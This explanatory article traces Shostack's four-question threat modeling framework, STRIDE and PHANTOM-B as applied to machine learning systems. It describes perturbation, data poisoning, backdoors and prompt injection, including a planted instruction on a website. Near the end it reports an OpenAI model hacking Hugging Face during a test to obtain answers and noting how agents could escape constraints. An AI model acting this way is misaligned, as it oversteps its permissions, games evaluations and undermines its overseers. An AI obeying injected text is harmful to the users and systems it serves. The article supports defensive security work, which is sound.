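# Adam Shostack's four-question threat modeling framework applied to machine learning systems

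## The four questions, data flow diagrams and STRIDE, 1999 to 2014

Threat modeling is a consistent method for anticipating problems with a system, and it works best while the design can still change. In software security, the people making a program usually look at a diagram of it, work out how someone could abuse it, and decide what to do about each problem. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, led this work at Microsoft in the late 2000s. He wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014) and founded a consultancy, Shostack + Associates, in 2016. He reduced threat modeling to four plain questions. Engineers now ask the same questions about machine learning systems, but in 2026 Shostack added a separate list of threats, PHANTOM-B, for large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

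### The four questions

Shostack (2024) explains the current version of the questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" For each problem it finds, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" Finally, it asks "Did we do a good job?" Shostack thinks the questions work as well for crossing a busy street as for computer systems. He cares about their exact wording because people who rephrase them often lose nuance or flexibility.

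Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it limits the discussion to code that is about to change anyway. A team that asks what it is building tends to analyse the whole system, including the parts that already exist and are hard to change, and so keeps reopening old decisions.

"We" replaced "you" for a different reason. "What are you working on?" sounds like a visiting consultant and sets security people against developers. "We" also makes the point of view the team's own. If one team writes a mobile app and another writes the servers behind it, each can do most about its own part. But *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues including Shostack, warned that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined, so two teams that each model their own half could miss them. Shostack would like the teams to collaborate on the whole, but he points out that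 the wider the view, the less of it the people in the room can change.

The second question avoids the word "threat", whose meaning technical people like to argue about. An executive can answer it without any security vocabulary.

In the third question Shostack chose "going to do" over "fix" because fixing is only one of the possible responses. He names four, and Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* has short definitions of them:

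- To mitigate a risk is to make it harder for anyone to take advantage of the threat.
- To eliminate it is to remove the feature or interface that creates the threat.
- To transfer it is to make someone else responsible, such as an insurer, or a customer who has to change the default settings.
- To accept it is to live with the threat, because the effort of mitigating or eliminating it would undermine the purpose of the project.

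Transferring a risk moves the responsibility for it but can leave the threat unchanged. The third question says "going to do" because the team adds the problems it finds to its ordinary list of work. Shostack does not count the repairs as part of threat modeling, just as companies don't charge the cost of fixing bugs to the testers who found them. Counting the repairs would make threat modeling look slow and expensive.

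"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found some threats and whether it had filed bugs. Shostack later widened it to whether the work was effective and efficient, and whether the participants would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement that he helped to write, uses the wording "a good enough job". He grants that "enough" takes some pressure off beginners. But it is hard to say what would be enough, and Shostack adds in *Shostack's Four Question Frame for Threat Modeling* that he misses the aspiration. In the same note he admits that he regularly asks the "good enough" version himself, because the aim is a better system, not a fine threat model.

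Other people rephrase the questions freely. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that develops web standards, has five questions. It adds one about who may use or be affected by the technology, and keeps the phrase "good enough".

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores, and the data moving between them. The diagrams date from the 1970s. *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes the later addition of trust boundaries as critical.

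Shostack's *DFD3* defines five symbols, including a sharp-cornered rectangle for an external entity, which is any person or system beyond the team's control. A rounded rectangle is a process, which is any running code. A drum is a data store, such as a file, a database or a browser cookie, and an arrow is a data flow. What counts as an external entity depends on who draws the diagram. Engineers at a bank would draw a budgeting app as an external entity, and the app's engineers would draw the bank as one.

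The fifth symbol, a dashed or dotted box, is the trust boundary. It marks where data or control passes between parts of a system that are controlled by different parties or trusted differently. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues thought it was perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack explains that the second edition of his book, due in February 2027, will just call it a "boundary" because some students got stuck on the meaning of "trust".

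The trust boundary is still useful because threats tend to cluster where data crosses it, which gives a team a place to start. Hernan and colleagues write that a hard-core theorist would ignore data flows that never cross the boundary, because everything inside it is trustworthy by definition, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They recommend spending most effort on the flows that cross and some on the others, in case the boundary is in the wrong place. For instance, a designer may assume that a database shares a machine with the program that writes to it, and then somebody puts the database on a remote server.

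### STRIDE

Microsoft's teams used STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, for the second question. Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have. Shostack (2007) set them out in *STRIDE chart* for developers new to the terms.

Spoofing is impersonating something or someone else, and it violates authentication. Shostack's examples are impersonating Bill Gates's account name, the address microsoft.com and a Windows system file. Tampering is modifying data or code without permission, and it violates integrity. Repudiation is claiming not to have done something, whether or not the claim is true. It violates non-repudiation, which in practice means having records good enough to settle the dispute. Information disclosure is exposing information to someone who has no right to see it, and it violates confidentiality. Denial of service violates availability, for example by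 crashing a website or overloading it. Elevation of privilege is gaining the ability to do something forbidden, and it violates authorization. The classic case is a stranger on the internet who can run commands on your machine.

Microsoft used to ask teams to brainstorm about threats and found that they did better with some structure. It settled on STRIDE per element, which is based on the observation that different parts of a diagram tend to face different threats. The table follows Hernan and colleagues, but adds that repudiation matters for a data store when the store holds logs. This addition comes from *Threat Trees*, an appendix to Shostack's book (2014).

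| Threat | Property violated | Outside party | Process | Data flow | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | yes | yes | | |
| Tampering | Integrity | | yes | yes | yes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | yes | yes | | logs only |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | | yes | yes | yes |
| Denial of service | Availability | | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | | yes | | |

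The blank cells are judgements about where threats usually show up, and some are open to dispute. In the same appendix, Shostack also includes spoofing of a data flow because some people naturally think of it that way, but he warns that the results overlap heavily with other cells.

The table came from an unpublished analysis, by two Microsoft employees, of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and cases handled by Microsoft's security response team. Shostack did not claim in his 2008 paper that it applied universally. It concentrates on the sort of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he suggested that other organisations might extend it or replace it with their own list. The table therefore roughly summarises where one company's products used to be vulnerable, and quite different software could well need a different one.

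### A worked example

For example, a dental practice might want patients to request appointments on its website. A patient fills in a form, and a web application checks the entries and writes them to a database. One rule of thumb in Hernan and colleagues is that every data store needs a reader as well as a writer, so the diagram must also show the receptionist who reads the requests, whom a first sketch would probably leave out. Another is that data cannot move between a person and a disk without a process in between, so the receptionist also reads the requests through the web application.

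That makes seven elements: two outside parties, one process, one data store and three data flows. A trust boundary surrounds the application and the database. The table gives 22 threats to consider for these elements. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, offers a quicker estimate of about five threats per element, which would give about 35. That is too high here because only processes are subject to all six types of threat, and this diagram has just one process.

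Most of the 22 deserve a few seconds. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, an engineer counted at least 18 threats against a similarly tiny diagram and conceded that many or most of them weren't meaningful. For the dental practice, these seem worth an actual discussion:

- Someone could request an appointment in another patient's name (spoofing), or a patient who missed one could deny ever having asked for it (repudiation).
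- Someone on the same café network could read what the patient types, if the connection has no encryption (information disclosure).
- Someone could type database commands into a field of the form. If the application passes them along carelessly, the database runs them, and a stranger can now do what only the application should be able to do. This is SQL injection, a form of elevation of privilege.
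- Someone could fill the database with junk requests until it accepts no more (denial of service).

The practice can mitigate the eavesdropping by encrypting the connection, and the injection by making sure the database treats form entries only as data. If the form also has a field for an insurance number, deleting the field eliminates that disclosure threat, and the receptionist can ask for the number by phone. A contract with a hosting company transfers responsibility for the server. The practice may accept the risk that junk requests could disable the form for an afternoon, since patients can still call.

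For the fourth question, Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* recommends checking whether the diagram represents the code, whether the team has considered each type of threat against each element, and whether it has filed and fixed a bug for every threat.

Even a careful STRIDE analysis can miss simple attacks. Hernan and colleagues worked through a longer example, a system that collects figures from a sales force. Only a ready-made list of questions about tampering led them to a very simple attack, in which a salesman submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The six categories help a team decide where to look, but the team needs another source for knowledge of particular attacks.

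### From the 1999 memo to the 2014 book

STRIDE is older than the four questions. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft article, recommended that all the company's product teams use STRIDE in the design phase. It distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A threat is anything that could have an undesirable effect on the system, malicious or not; a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible; an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. In Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the article revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the search for threats. Experts of the time, including Shostack, published the results of their own hard thinking, while Kohnfelder and Garg offered a model to help other people find problems.

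The process then grew. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack recalls that it had 17 steps when he arrived at Microsoft, beginning with a list of assumptions that nobody ever used, and that he cut it to five steps and later to four. But *The trouble with threat modeling* (Shostack, 2007) and his 2008 paper both mention as many as 11 steps. The dates also don't quite fit the order he recalls. In a conference talk in April 2008, Shostack (2008) presented four steps (model, identify threats, mitigate, validate), while his magazine article that July had five, with redesign and filing bugs as separate steps.

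Shostack consistently objected to the long versions because he believed that people had taken techniques proven among experts and given them to novices without noticing what would stop working. One step was to list the assets that the software owns, but an engineer responsible for a graphics library would have no idea what to list. Standard advice also included thinking like an attacker. To show security experts how little this helps novices, Shostack liked to ask them to think like a professional chef.

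The four questions first appeared in Shostack's 2014 book, in slightly different words from today's. In a review of the book titled *Threat Modeling*, Austin (2014) quotes the first as "What are you building?" and the last as "Did you do a decent job of analysis?" The third used "should" where the current version uses "going to". The 2014 wording broke two of the rules that Shostack now defends, and his reasons for the current wording come partly from what he has learned since.

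Evidence that the method works comes mainly from people who use it. Hernan and colleagues reported that Microsoft's teams nearly always found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they gave no figures. Austin had students in a programming class play Elevation of Privilege, Shostack's card game built on STRIDE, and they found many more threats in a sample application than with earlier checklists. He added that this was in no way a scientific study. When a reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

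### The parts of a machine learning system

The same symbols can describe a machine learning system. It starts from training data, a collection of examples such as labelled photographs or pages of text, often from many outside sources. During training, a program repeatedly runs the examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they sit in a file that someone could copy or alter like any other. The deployed model is a running program that loads the weights, receives inputs from users or other software, and computes outputs, usually without changing the weights. On a data flow diagram, the training data and the weights are data stores, training and the deployed model are processes, and a trust boundary runs wherever outsiders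 supply examples or inputs. No programmer wrote the weights line by line, as one would write the code for the dental practice's web form, so nobody can read through them to find out what the model will do with a new input. Shostack (2014) already allowed for attacks on such systems in *Experimental Approaches*, a late chapter of the book.

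## First applications to machine learning, 2014 to 2025

### A second-order threat

The 2014 chapter collects methods that looked promising but still had a known problem, such as having worked only for their inventors. One is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn. Shostack had noticed that defenders were using machine learning to authenticate people and detect spam, and that attackers had started attacking the detectors. He called these attacks a "second-order threat", which matters when machine learning is itself the mitigation. For example, a spammer who works out how to fool a spam filter is a second-order threat, while the spam itself is the first-order threat.

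Most of the passage summarises a 2011 paper by Huang and co-authors that sorts attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or probes the finished system, whether the attack harms integrity, availability or privacy, and how narrowly the attacker picks a target. Shostack suggested a simpler reading of the second property, in which getting spam past a filter is an attack on integrity, and making the filter block so much real mail that nobody can use it is an attack on availability. He thought the privacy attacks looked like a subset of information disclosure. He was already describing attacks on machine learning in STRIDE terms, although he drew no diagram and worked through no example.

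Shostack expected the field to "explode" as more people came to believe that machine learning would solve their security problems. He also admitted that nobody had a clean model of how machine learning mitigates threats, so he couldn't say exactly where attacks on it would do damage. By 2020, when he returned to the subject, companies were putting machine learning into products that had nothing to do with security, and the label no longer fitted. For example, fooling a model that reads X-rays is a first-order threat to the patient.

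### Microsoft's guidance and the altered X-ray

In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues extended Microsoft's existing threat modeling practice to machine learning in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. They organised it around a companion document, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which lists 11 attacks and 6 unintentional failures. Shostack reviewed both documents in January 2020 in *Threat Modeling Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modeling, and sympathetic, because conversations with people at OpenAI had shown him how hard it is to model what can go wrong with these systems.

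His most detailed objection concerns the perturbation attack, a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that changes a model's output. One column of *Failure Modes* records whether an attacker violates traditional notions of access and authorization. In the perturbation scenario, someone adds noise to an X-ray image, and the model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal. According to the document, the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack thought the column perfectly illustrated why people should draw diagrams.

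In a hospital system of the kind Shostack had in mind, an X-ray machine might send an image to the hospital's store of clinical images. The model would read the image from there and return a prediction to a doctor. A copy of the image might also leave the hospital, and he imagines it ending up on Instagram.

Anyone can add noise to the Instagram copy, but the model never reads that copy, so the noise doesn't affect any diagnosis. To do harm, the attacker has to put the altered image back, which requires permission to write to the clinical store. Shostack adds that this is true even if the copy is in DICOM, the format hospitals use for medical images. The attacker could instead alter the image on its way into the store or from the store to the model, but would then need access to the hospital's network. All of these routes cross the trust boundary around the hospital's systems, and all are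 tampering, the T in STRIDE. Shostack therefore counted at least one traditional misuse where Microsoft had found none.

Microsoft's claim makes more sense for a different system. Marshall and colleagues point out that many attacks begin with legitimate access to an interface that lets outsiders query a model. Suppose the hospital let other clinics upload their own X-rays for a reading. Someone at a clinic could add the noise before uploading, with no privilege beyond an ordinary account, and it is debatable whether changing your own file counts as tampering. Each side can be right about its own system, but *Failure Modes* did not specify which system its claim covered. Shostack asked for either a diagram showing the attacker's location or a precise definition of "misuse" and "traditional notions".

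More importantly for STRIDE, he conceded in the same discussion that he would not expect analysts using it to discover perturbation attacks without special training. "Tampering" is a reasonable name for the attack once somebody has described it. But an engineer who asks how someone could tamper with an X-ray will probably think of swapping one patient's image for another's. The word does not suggest that noise too faint to see could reverse the result. The engineer would then recommend restricting who can write to the store, which protects the hospital in Shostack's example but not the service that accepts uploads. That service needs a defence in the model itself. One such defence listed by Marshall and colleagues is adversarial training, which adds known perturbed examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

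Marshall and colleagues also told readers to rethink trust boundaries and to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier. In one of their examples, a company collects oil futures data from a well-known website to train its models. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection and alters the figures, and the company trains on them without noticing. This is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

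Shostack could not tell why Microsoft's advice was a new view of trust boundaries rather than a reminder to track all of them. The website is an external entity and its data crosses a trust boundary on the way in, so a team that puts its training data on the diagram will see the problem. He seems right about the diagram, but Microsoft also addressed what to do once the data is inside. Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, partly because there were no standard ways to detect it, so they asked whether a team could trace a bad entry back to its source and return to an earlier version of the model. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance identifies a boundary that is easier to overlook, around the software that assembles a language model's prompt (the text it receives) from retrieved and stored material.

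Shostack's other complaints were about timing and coverage. Marshall and colleagues wrote their long list of questions for security design reviews, and he feared readers would think of threat modeling as something a security adviser does just before release. He rewrote several questions in the future tense. "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" became "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", which a team can answer while it can still choose another source. He also added a question about what the team will do to bring in each new data source.

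Shostack noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolls or bad publicity. He suspected the influence of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had goaded into posting racist messages in 2016. He found very little about bias, such as facial recognition that works less well for some races, or software that rates a résumé by the applicant's name. Microsoft might have meant to cover bias under "distributional shifts", where the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. Shostack thought this a poor prompt for considering bias, because training data can represent the world accurately and still include its biases.

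Shostack ended by asking whether teams should treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, an approach he was trying in his LinkedIn Learning courses, or use a new list, as Microsoft had chosen to do. He did not yet have an answer, but he eventually wrote a new list for language models, PHANTOM-B.

### Husky AI

The same year, *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described trying the first option on a small but real system. The system, Husky AI, is an image classifier that decides whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. The blogger built it to attack it, and modeled its threats in preparation. Microsoft's threat modeling tool generated 96 threats from the diagram. The blogger valued the tool's thoroughness but found many of the threats repetitive, and used STRIDE to pick out the ones worth pursuing.

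Most attacks on the machine learning parts fitted easily into the STRIDE categories. Altering the stored training images is tampering. Reading the model file is information disclosure, a risk the author accepted because the weights would already have been public if not for GitHub's upload limit. Under repudiation, the author identified an easily forgotten threat, that someone could retrain the model to add a backdoor and then deny having touched the file. Husky AI had no mitigation for this, and the author wasn't sure whether it kept any log that could show who had changed the file. One attack, in which outsiders poison the model by uploading mislabelled pictures, did not apply because Husky AI did not learn from what its users sent.

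Perturbation was the exception. The author classified it as spoofing, since the attacker tries to trick the algorithm into misclassifying an image, but the appendix to the same post lists it under tampering. Marshall and colleagues had compared the targeted forms to elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model, and the random forms to denial of service. Counting Shostack, who classified it as tampering, practitioners had put perturbation under four of STRIDE's six headings.

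The heading a team used would matter little if the team had thought of the attack. Husky AI is weak evidence on whether STRIDE helps a team do that, because its author refers readers to *Failure Modes* and evidently knew about perturbation beforehand. The exercise shows that STRIDE can accommodate most known attacks on a small classifier, but Shostack's doubt was about people who have never heard of those attacks.

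### Berryville's 78 risks

A longer list can supply that missing knowledge. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020), a research group led by the software security specialist Gary McGraw, published a risk analysis of a generic machine learning system. The analysis divides the system into nine components, from the raw data in the world to the model's outputs, and lists 78 specific risks to them. It identifies the top ten of these and separately lists ten risks to the system as a whole.

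Shostack reviewed it in February, in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recognised his own framework in its model of the system, list of what can go wrong and set of controls. But when he imagined using the list, he could not tell which issues to consider under which heading. For example, "data confidentiality" and "storage" are separate risks to raw data, though he expected storage to raise confidentiality questions. The list also mixes things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong and consequences such as legal trouble. It labels tampering with input data "trustworthiness", and it repeats general risks across components, which makes it feel redundant.

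He described these as challenges, "not fatal flaws", and said they could be tested by giving the document to its intended readers and watching how they get on. He guessed that specialists in machine learning security would do better with it than machine learning engineers or ordinary security staff.

The more basic difference between Berryville's list and STRIDE is how people use them. An engineer can remember STRIDE's six words and apply them to a diagram in an afternoon. Shostack thought the 78 risks were more like a library than a mnemonic or a checklist, and he asked whether senior engineers were meant to discuss them over a series of meetings. He concluded that the work was more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool, although somebody could build its core into a tool. Berryville described the work similarly, as a generic baseline to make the analysis of a specific system easier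 and more consistent, and said that securing a system requires examining its particular design. The baseline can teach a team about perturbation before it starts, but the team still has to work out which of the 78 risks apply to what it is building.

### Threats to a model and threats from it

By 2023 Shostack had found a more basic confusion about what people meant by threat modeling machine learning. Some meant threats to the systems, others meant threats from them, and a few meant the threat to their jobs. He drew the diagrams in *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* to separate these meanings. The post has no date, but it comes directly after *When will Adam be replaced by ChatGPT?* (2023), a joke post from around 1 April, in Shostack + Associates' list of posts.

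The first two diagrams are deliberately similar. The first shows attacks on the model, including model theft and prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. In the second, the attacker is a user who asks the model to write an email and gets a phishing message to send to someone else. The model works as intended, and the victim may be someone who never uses it. A team that draws only the first diagram can protect its model well and still release a tool that makes fraud easier.

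The other three diagrams compare designs for obtaining training data. Their left halves are identical so that readers notice the differences on the right, which shows where the data comes from. One diagram shows Tay, with "racist garbage" flowing in from Twitter. Shostack was fairly sure he had the mechanism wrong, since Microsoft would not have retrained a full model every time somebody sent Tay a message, but he wanted people to see that the design had no "data quality process".

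Drawing the problem this way is useful because it exposes a missing check. In the dental practice's diagram, a patient's entries reach the database only through the web application, which checks them, whereas in the drawing of Tay, text from strangers crosses the trust boundary and becomes training data without any check on whether the model should learn from it. McGraw also uses Tay as a warning, but locates the danger in online learning. A system that keeps adjusting itself while in use can drift from its purpose, and clever attackers can add to the drift. On McGraw's account, a company might stop the model from learning in use, while Shostack's drawing suggests that the company could let it keep learning and filter its input. The diagram doesn't show how well such a filter would work against a determined crowd.

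That spring Shostack also applied the third question, about what a team is going to do. Microsoft and Twitch had just cut AI ethics teams, and in *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he suggested this was because software developers organise their work around bugs and tickets, whereas responsible AI researchers often ask them to stop and reflect, which produces neither. One person who had lost a job recalled that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. Shostack asked what would count as a "stop-ship bug" in a model, a defect serious enough to hold back a release, and said he might have missed the work that defined one. His evidence is thin, mainly press reports and a conversation from about twenty years before, and he allowed that more actionable tasks might not be enough and that regulation might be needed.

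### Three ways to run a model, four uses

Two conference talks from 2024, both titled *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI*, covered different subjects, which shows how little the vocabulary had settled. Cox (2024) quoted the Threat Modeling Manifesto's version of the four questions and applied them to attacks on AI systems, starting with where the data comes from and who governs it. Shostack's talk, given that August, was about how language models can help people do threat modeling, according to a summary in the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

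His remedy was a grid, which he set out in *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The post is undated but probably comes from early 2025, since it describes as recent a Google report on attackers' use of AI that the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) dates to January of that year. One side of the grid has three ways to run a language model. An organisation can train its own, operate a model that someone else trained (downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face), or call a model on another company's servers through an API, an interface for software. The other side has four uses:

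- offence, such as writing a phishing campaign or making a deepfake video;
- defence, such as filtering spam or detecting fraud;
- business value, such as a chatbot for customers;
- software development, including securing the code.

That makes twelve combinations. Shostack argues that a team should know which one it is in before it asks what can go wrong, and he gives examples for four of them. An attacker who trains a model needs a dataset of successful attacks, while an attacker who calls someone else's model has to get past its safety tools. A business that operates a model for its customers has to supply the safety tools, and a business that calls a model has to worry about the information it discloses in each call.

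The dental practice can illustrate the two business cases. Suppose it adds a chatbot that answers patients' questions by calling a model through an API. The diagram gains an external entity, the model's provider, and two data flows across the trust boundary, one in each direction. If a patient describes a toothache and mentions a heart condition, the provider receives that information too. The first threat to discuss is therefore information disclosure. The practice might remove names from the messages or agree with the provider on how long it may keep the messages.

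If the practice downloads a model and runs it on its own server, the provider disappears from the diagram and the patient's words stay inside the boundary. The diagram gains a new data store, the file of weights, which came from outside. Someone could have altered the file before the practice downloaded it, so tampering becomes a higher priority. The practice also has to decide for itself what happens when the chatbot gives dangerous advice about painkillers. The patients and the chatbot's purpose are the same in both cases, but a different answer to "What are we working on?" changes which threats come first.

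The grid also helps a team choose among published lists. Shostack recommends Berryville's later analysis of language models for those who train models. He thinks MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, suits those who call or operate models. He considers much other guidance not worth the time it takes to read, often because it doesn't make clear which situation it addresses. He also thinks some of it recommends work that nobody will do. For example, he says businesses are not going to fund the advice to "regularly monitor and review the LLM outputs".

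## PHANTOM-B, a threat list for language models, 2026

Shostack settled the question he had left open in 2020, for language models, by writing a separate list. He published it as a white paper, *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), in July 2026 and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. The name is a mnemonic for eight threats: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack thanks ChatGPT for the acrostic. Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the 1999 memo on STRIDE, was one of the reviewers.

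### Where the list applies

The white paper's data flow diagram shows a typical product. A client at another company sends requests to a front end, which passes them to a language model. The product's makers run the model themselves, using weights that somebody else trained and that they downloaded from Hugging Face. STRIDE applies to every part of the diagram, while PHANTOM-B applies only to the front end and the running model. The team should catch an attacker swapping the weights file during the download by using STRIDE, since that is ordinary tampering, but they need PHANTOM-B for a customer's message that persuades the model to ignore the company's rules.

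Shostack says the diagrams need no new symbols, even for recent inventions such as MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools and data. A language model does fit the symbol for a process, a rounded rectangle. But the same symbol also stands for programs that keep their instructions separate from their data, which a language model cannot reliably do. The diagram doesn't show this difference, so the team has to know about it from another source.

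PHANTOM-B is for people who call a model rather than train one. Shostack's earlier grid separated organisations that run a downloaded model from those that use a provider's, but here he counts both as callers. His launch post, *Why PHANTOM-B?*, explains that the list concentrates on what engineering and product teams can influence before a real deadline.

The white paper has nine questions for the eight threats. The extra one is about the data a model can reach, and it fits best under missing security engineering. In slightly simpler words, they are:

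| Threat | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone slip instructions into the model's input? |
| Hallucination | What if the model makes things up more than we hoped? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we treating the model as a person? |
| Non-explainability | When do we have to justify an output, and to whom? |
| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or because someone corrupted it? |
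| Over-reliance | What does the model decide and control, and does that give attackers more to aim at? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary security work? Do we control which data the model can reach and where that data can go? |
| Biases | Which biases does the model have, and are they acceptable for this use? |

Before the conference, Shostack + Associates (2026) described what goes wrong with language models as "a little different than attacks". Prompt injection and deliberate poisoning need an attacker, but most of the other threats can do harm without one. Anthropomorphization and over-reliance, for example, are mistakes by the team or its users.

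### Prompt injection and hallucination

Shostack compares prompt injection to SQL injection, the attack on the dental practice's form. The practice could set its database to treat a user's text only as data, but nobody can do this with a language model. The model receives the company's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the tokens reliably marks which ones have authority. Shostack therefore calls prompt injection currently unsolvable.

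In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into a chatbot. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in a document, an image or a web page that a model later reads. Shostack's own website contains a comment asking any model that summarises the page to praise his training courses. A multi-stage injection spreads the attack over several messages, which gets it past many filters. Shostack thinks these attacks became famous because they are easy to demonstrate and often funny. He compares them to the custom of proving a break-in on Windows by opening the calculator, which is harmless but shows that the attacker could have run something else. With a language model, the damage depends on what the model has permission to do.

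Hallucination is the usual name for output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Shostack points out that a model produces true and false answers by the same process of predicting tokens, so in a sense it is always hallucinating. Because there is no separate faulty part to repair, the team has to decide how much error its product can tolerate and how to catch the rest.

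One of Shostack's examples, that language models are "shockingly bad at math", is no longer true as a general statement about what models can do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

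People could accept that proof without taking Claude's word for any step, because a separate program checked them all. A chatbot that adds up a customer's invoice may have no such program, which is partly why the question about hallucination is still a good one. A team that asks it can add a check or do the sum in ordinary code.

### Anthropomorphization, over-reliance and non-explainability

Anthropomorphization means attributing human traits or intentions to something that isn't human. Chatbots encourage it by calling themselves "I". Shostack worries that engineers then rely on guilt or common sense to restrain the model, as they might with a new employee. For example, they write "do not do X" in its instructions and expect it to comply. The white paper raises only the possibility that mentioning X makes it more likely, but Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), the firm's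 summary of the Black Hat talk, states that such instructions tend to backfire. Neither supports the claim with an experiment, but a sentence in a prompt cannot enforce anything whether or not it backfires.

Over-reliance is easy to confuse with anthropomorphization, which is a mistaken belief about what the model is. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output because checking it would take time or money, or because the model is convenient to blame. An engineer can know that the model is a statistical program and still release code it wrote without reading it. In one of Shostack's classes, a student called a model-generated diagram "pretty good" although the class had already discussed trust boundaries and the diagram had none.

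*The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) suggests checkpoints as a remedy, such as asking a report's author whether they have checked the key facts, or having the reader ask which parts came from AI. Shostack's later example shows that a checkpoint can fail. His *Appsec roundup* (2026) for September and October discusses a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against 26,000 families, and the government resigned. Civil servants had reviewed every case that the algorithm flagged, and the families had rights of appeal on paper. The algorithm was not a language model, but people who review a language model's work also provide little protection if they lack the time and information to challenge the output.

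Non-explainability makes such a review harder. If a model screens job applications, the employer may have to say why it chose one applicant over another. Shostack avoids asking the model for the reason, because it will produce a plausible story instead of an accurate account of what it did. In the same roundup, he cites Anthropic research that found a model's written reasoning does not accurately reflect its calculations. Models are also probabilistic, so engineers who rerun a bad decision may get a different answer. The employer therefore needs evidence from outside the model, such as a record of each input and a written rule that a person or an ordinary program applied.

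### Models that act in unwanted ways

In the summer of 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face during a test of its abilities, apparently to steal the answers, and that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. One news story described notes the model had left "for future versions of itself". In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* (Shostack + Associates), Shostack replies that the notes could just as easily be reminders to cope with the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. He thinks that attributing human motives to the model distracts people from analysing what they see.

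He may well be right about the notes. But the model still spent days running commands on another company's systems, and the people who plan the next test have to allow for that, whatever they believe about its motives. It is also a mistake to conclude that a model without intentions will do only what its operators want.

The question about over-reliance covers much of what a team needs because it is about what the model controls. Shostack's examples of permissions include administrator rights, which let a model do anything to the machine it runs on; network access, which lets it reach every system that doesn't verify each request for itself; and login credentials, which let it do whatever those credentials allow. By listing these permissions, a team can estimate the worst the model could do and cut back unnecessary permissions without needing a theory of why the model might misbehave.

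That estimate is only as reliable as the barriers that enforce the permissions. According to the same news story, the OpenAI model also explained in its notes how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. None of PHANTOM-B's nine questions directly addresses whether the model might get around its limits. A team can cover this threat by treating the model as an attacker when applying STRIDE to the rest of the system.

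### Training issues and biases

Training issues include deliberate data poisoning and accidents, such as internet jokes that a model repeats as advice. Shostack writes that poisoning takes roughly 250 documents across a wide range of model sizes, a figure from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

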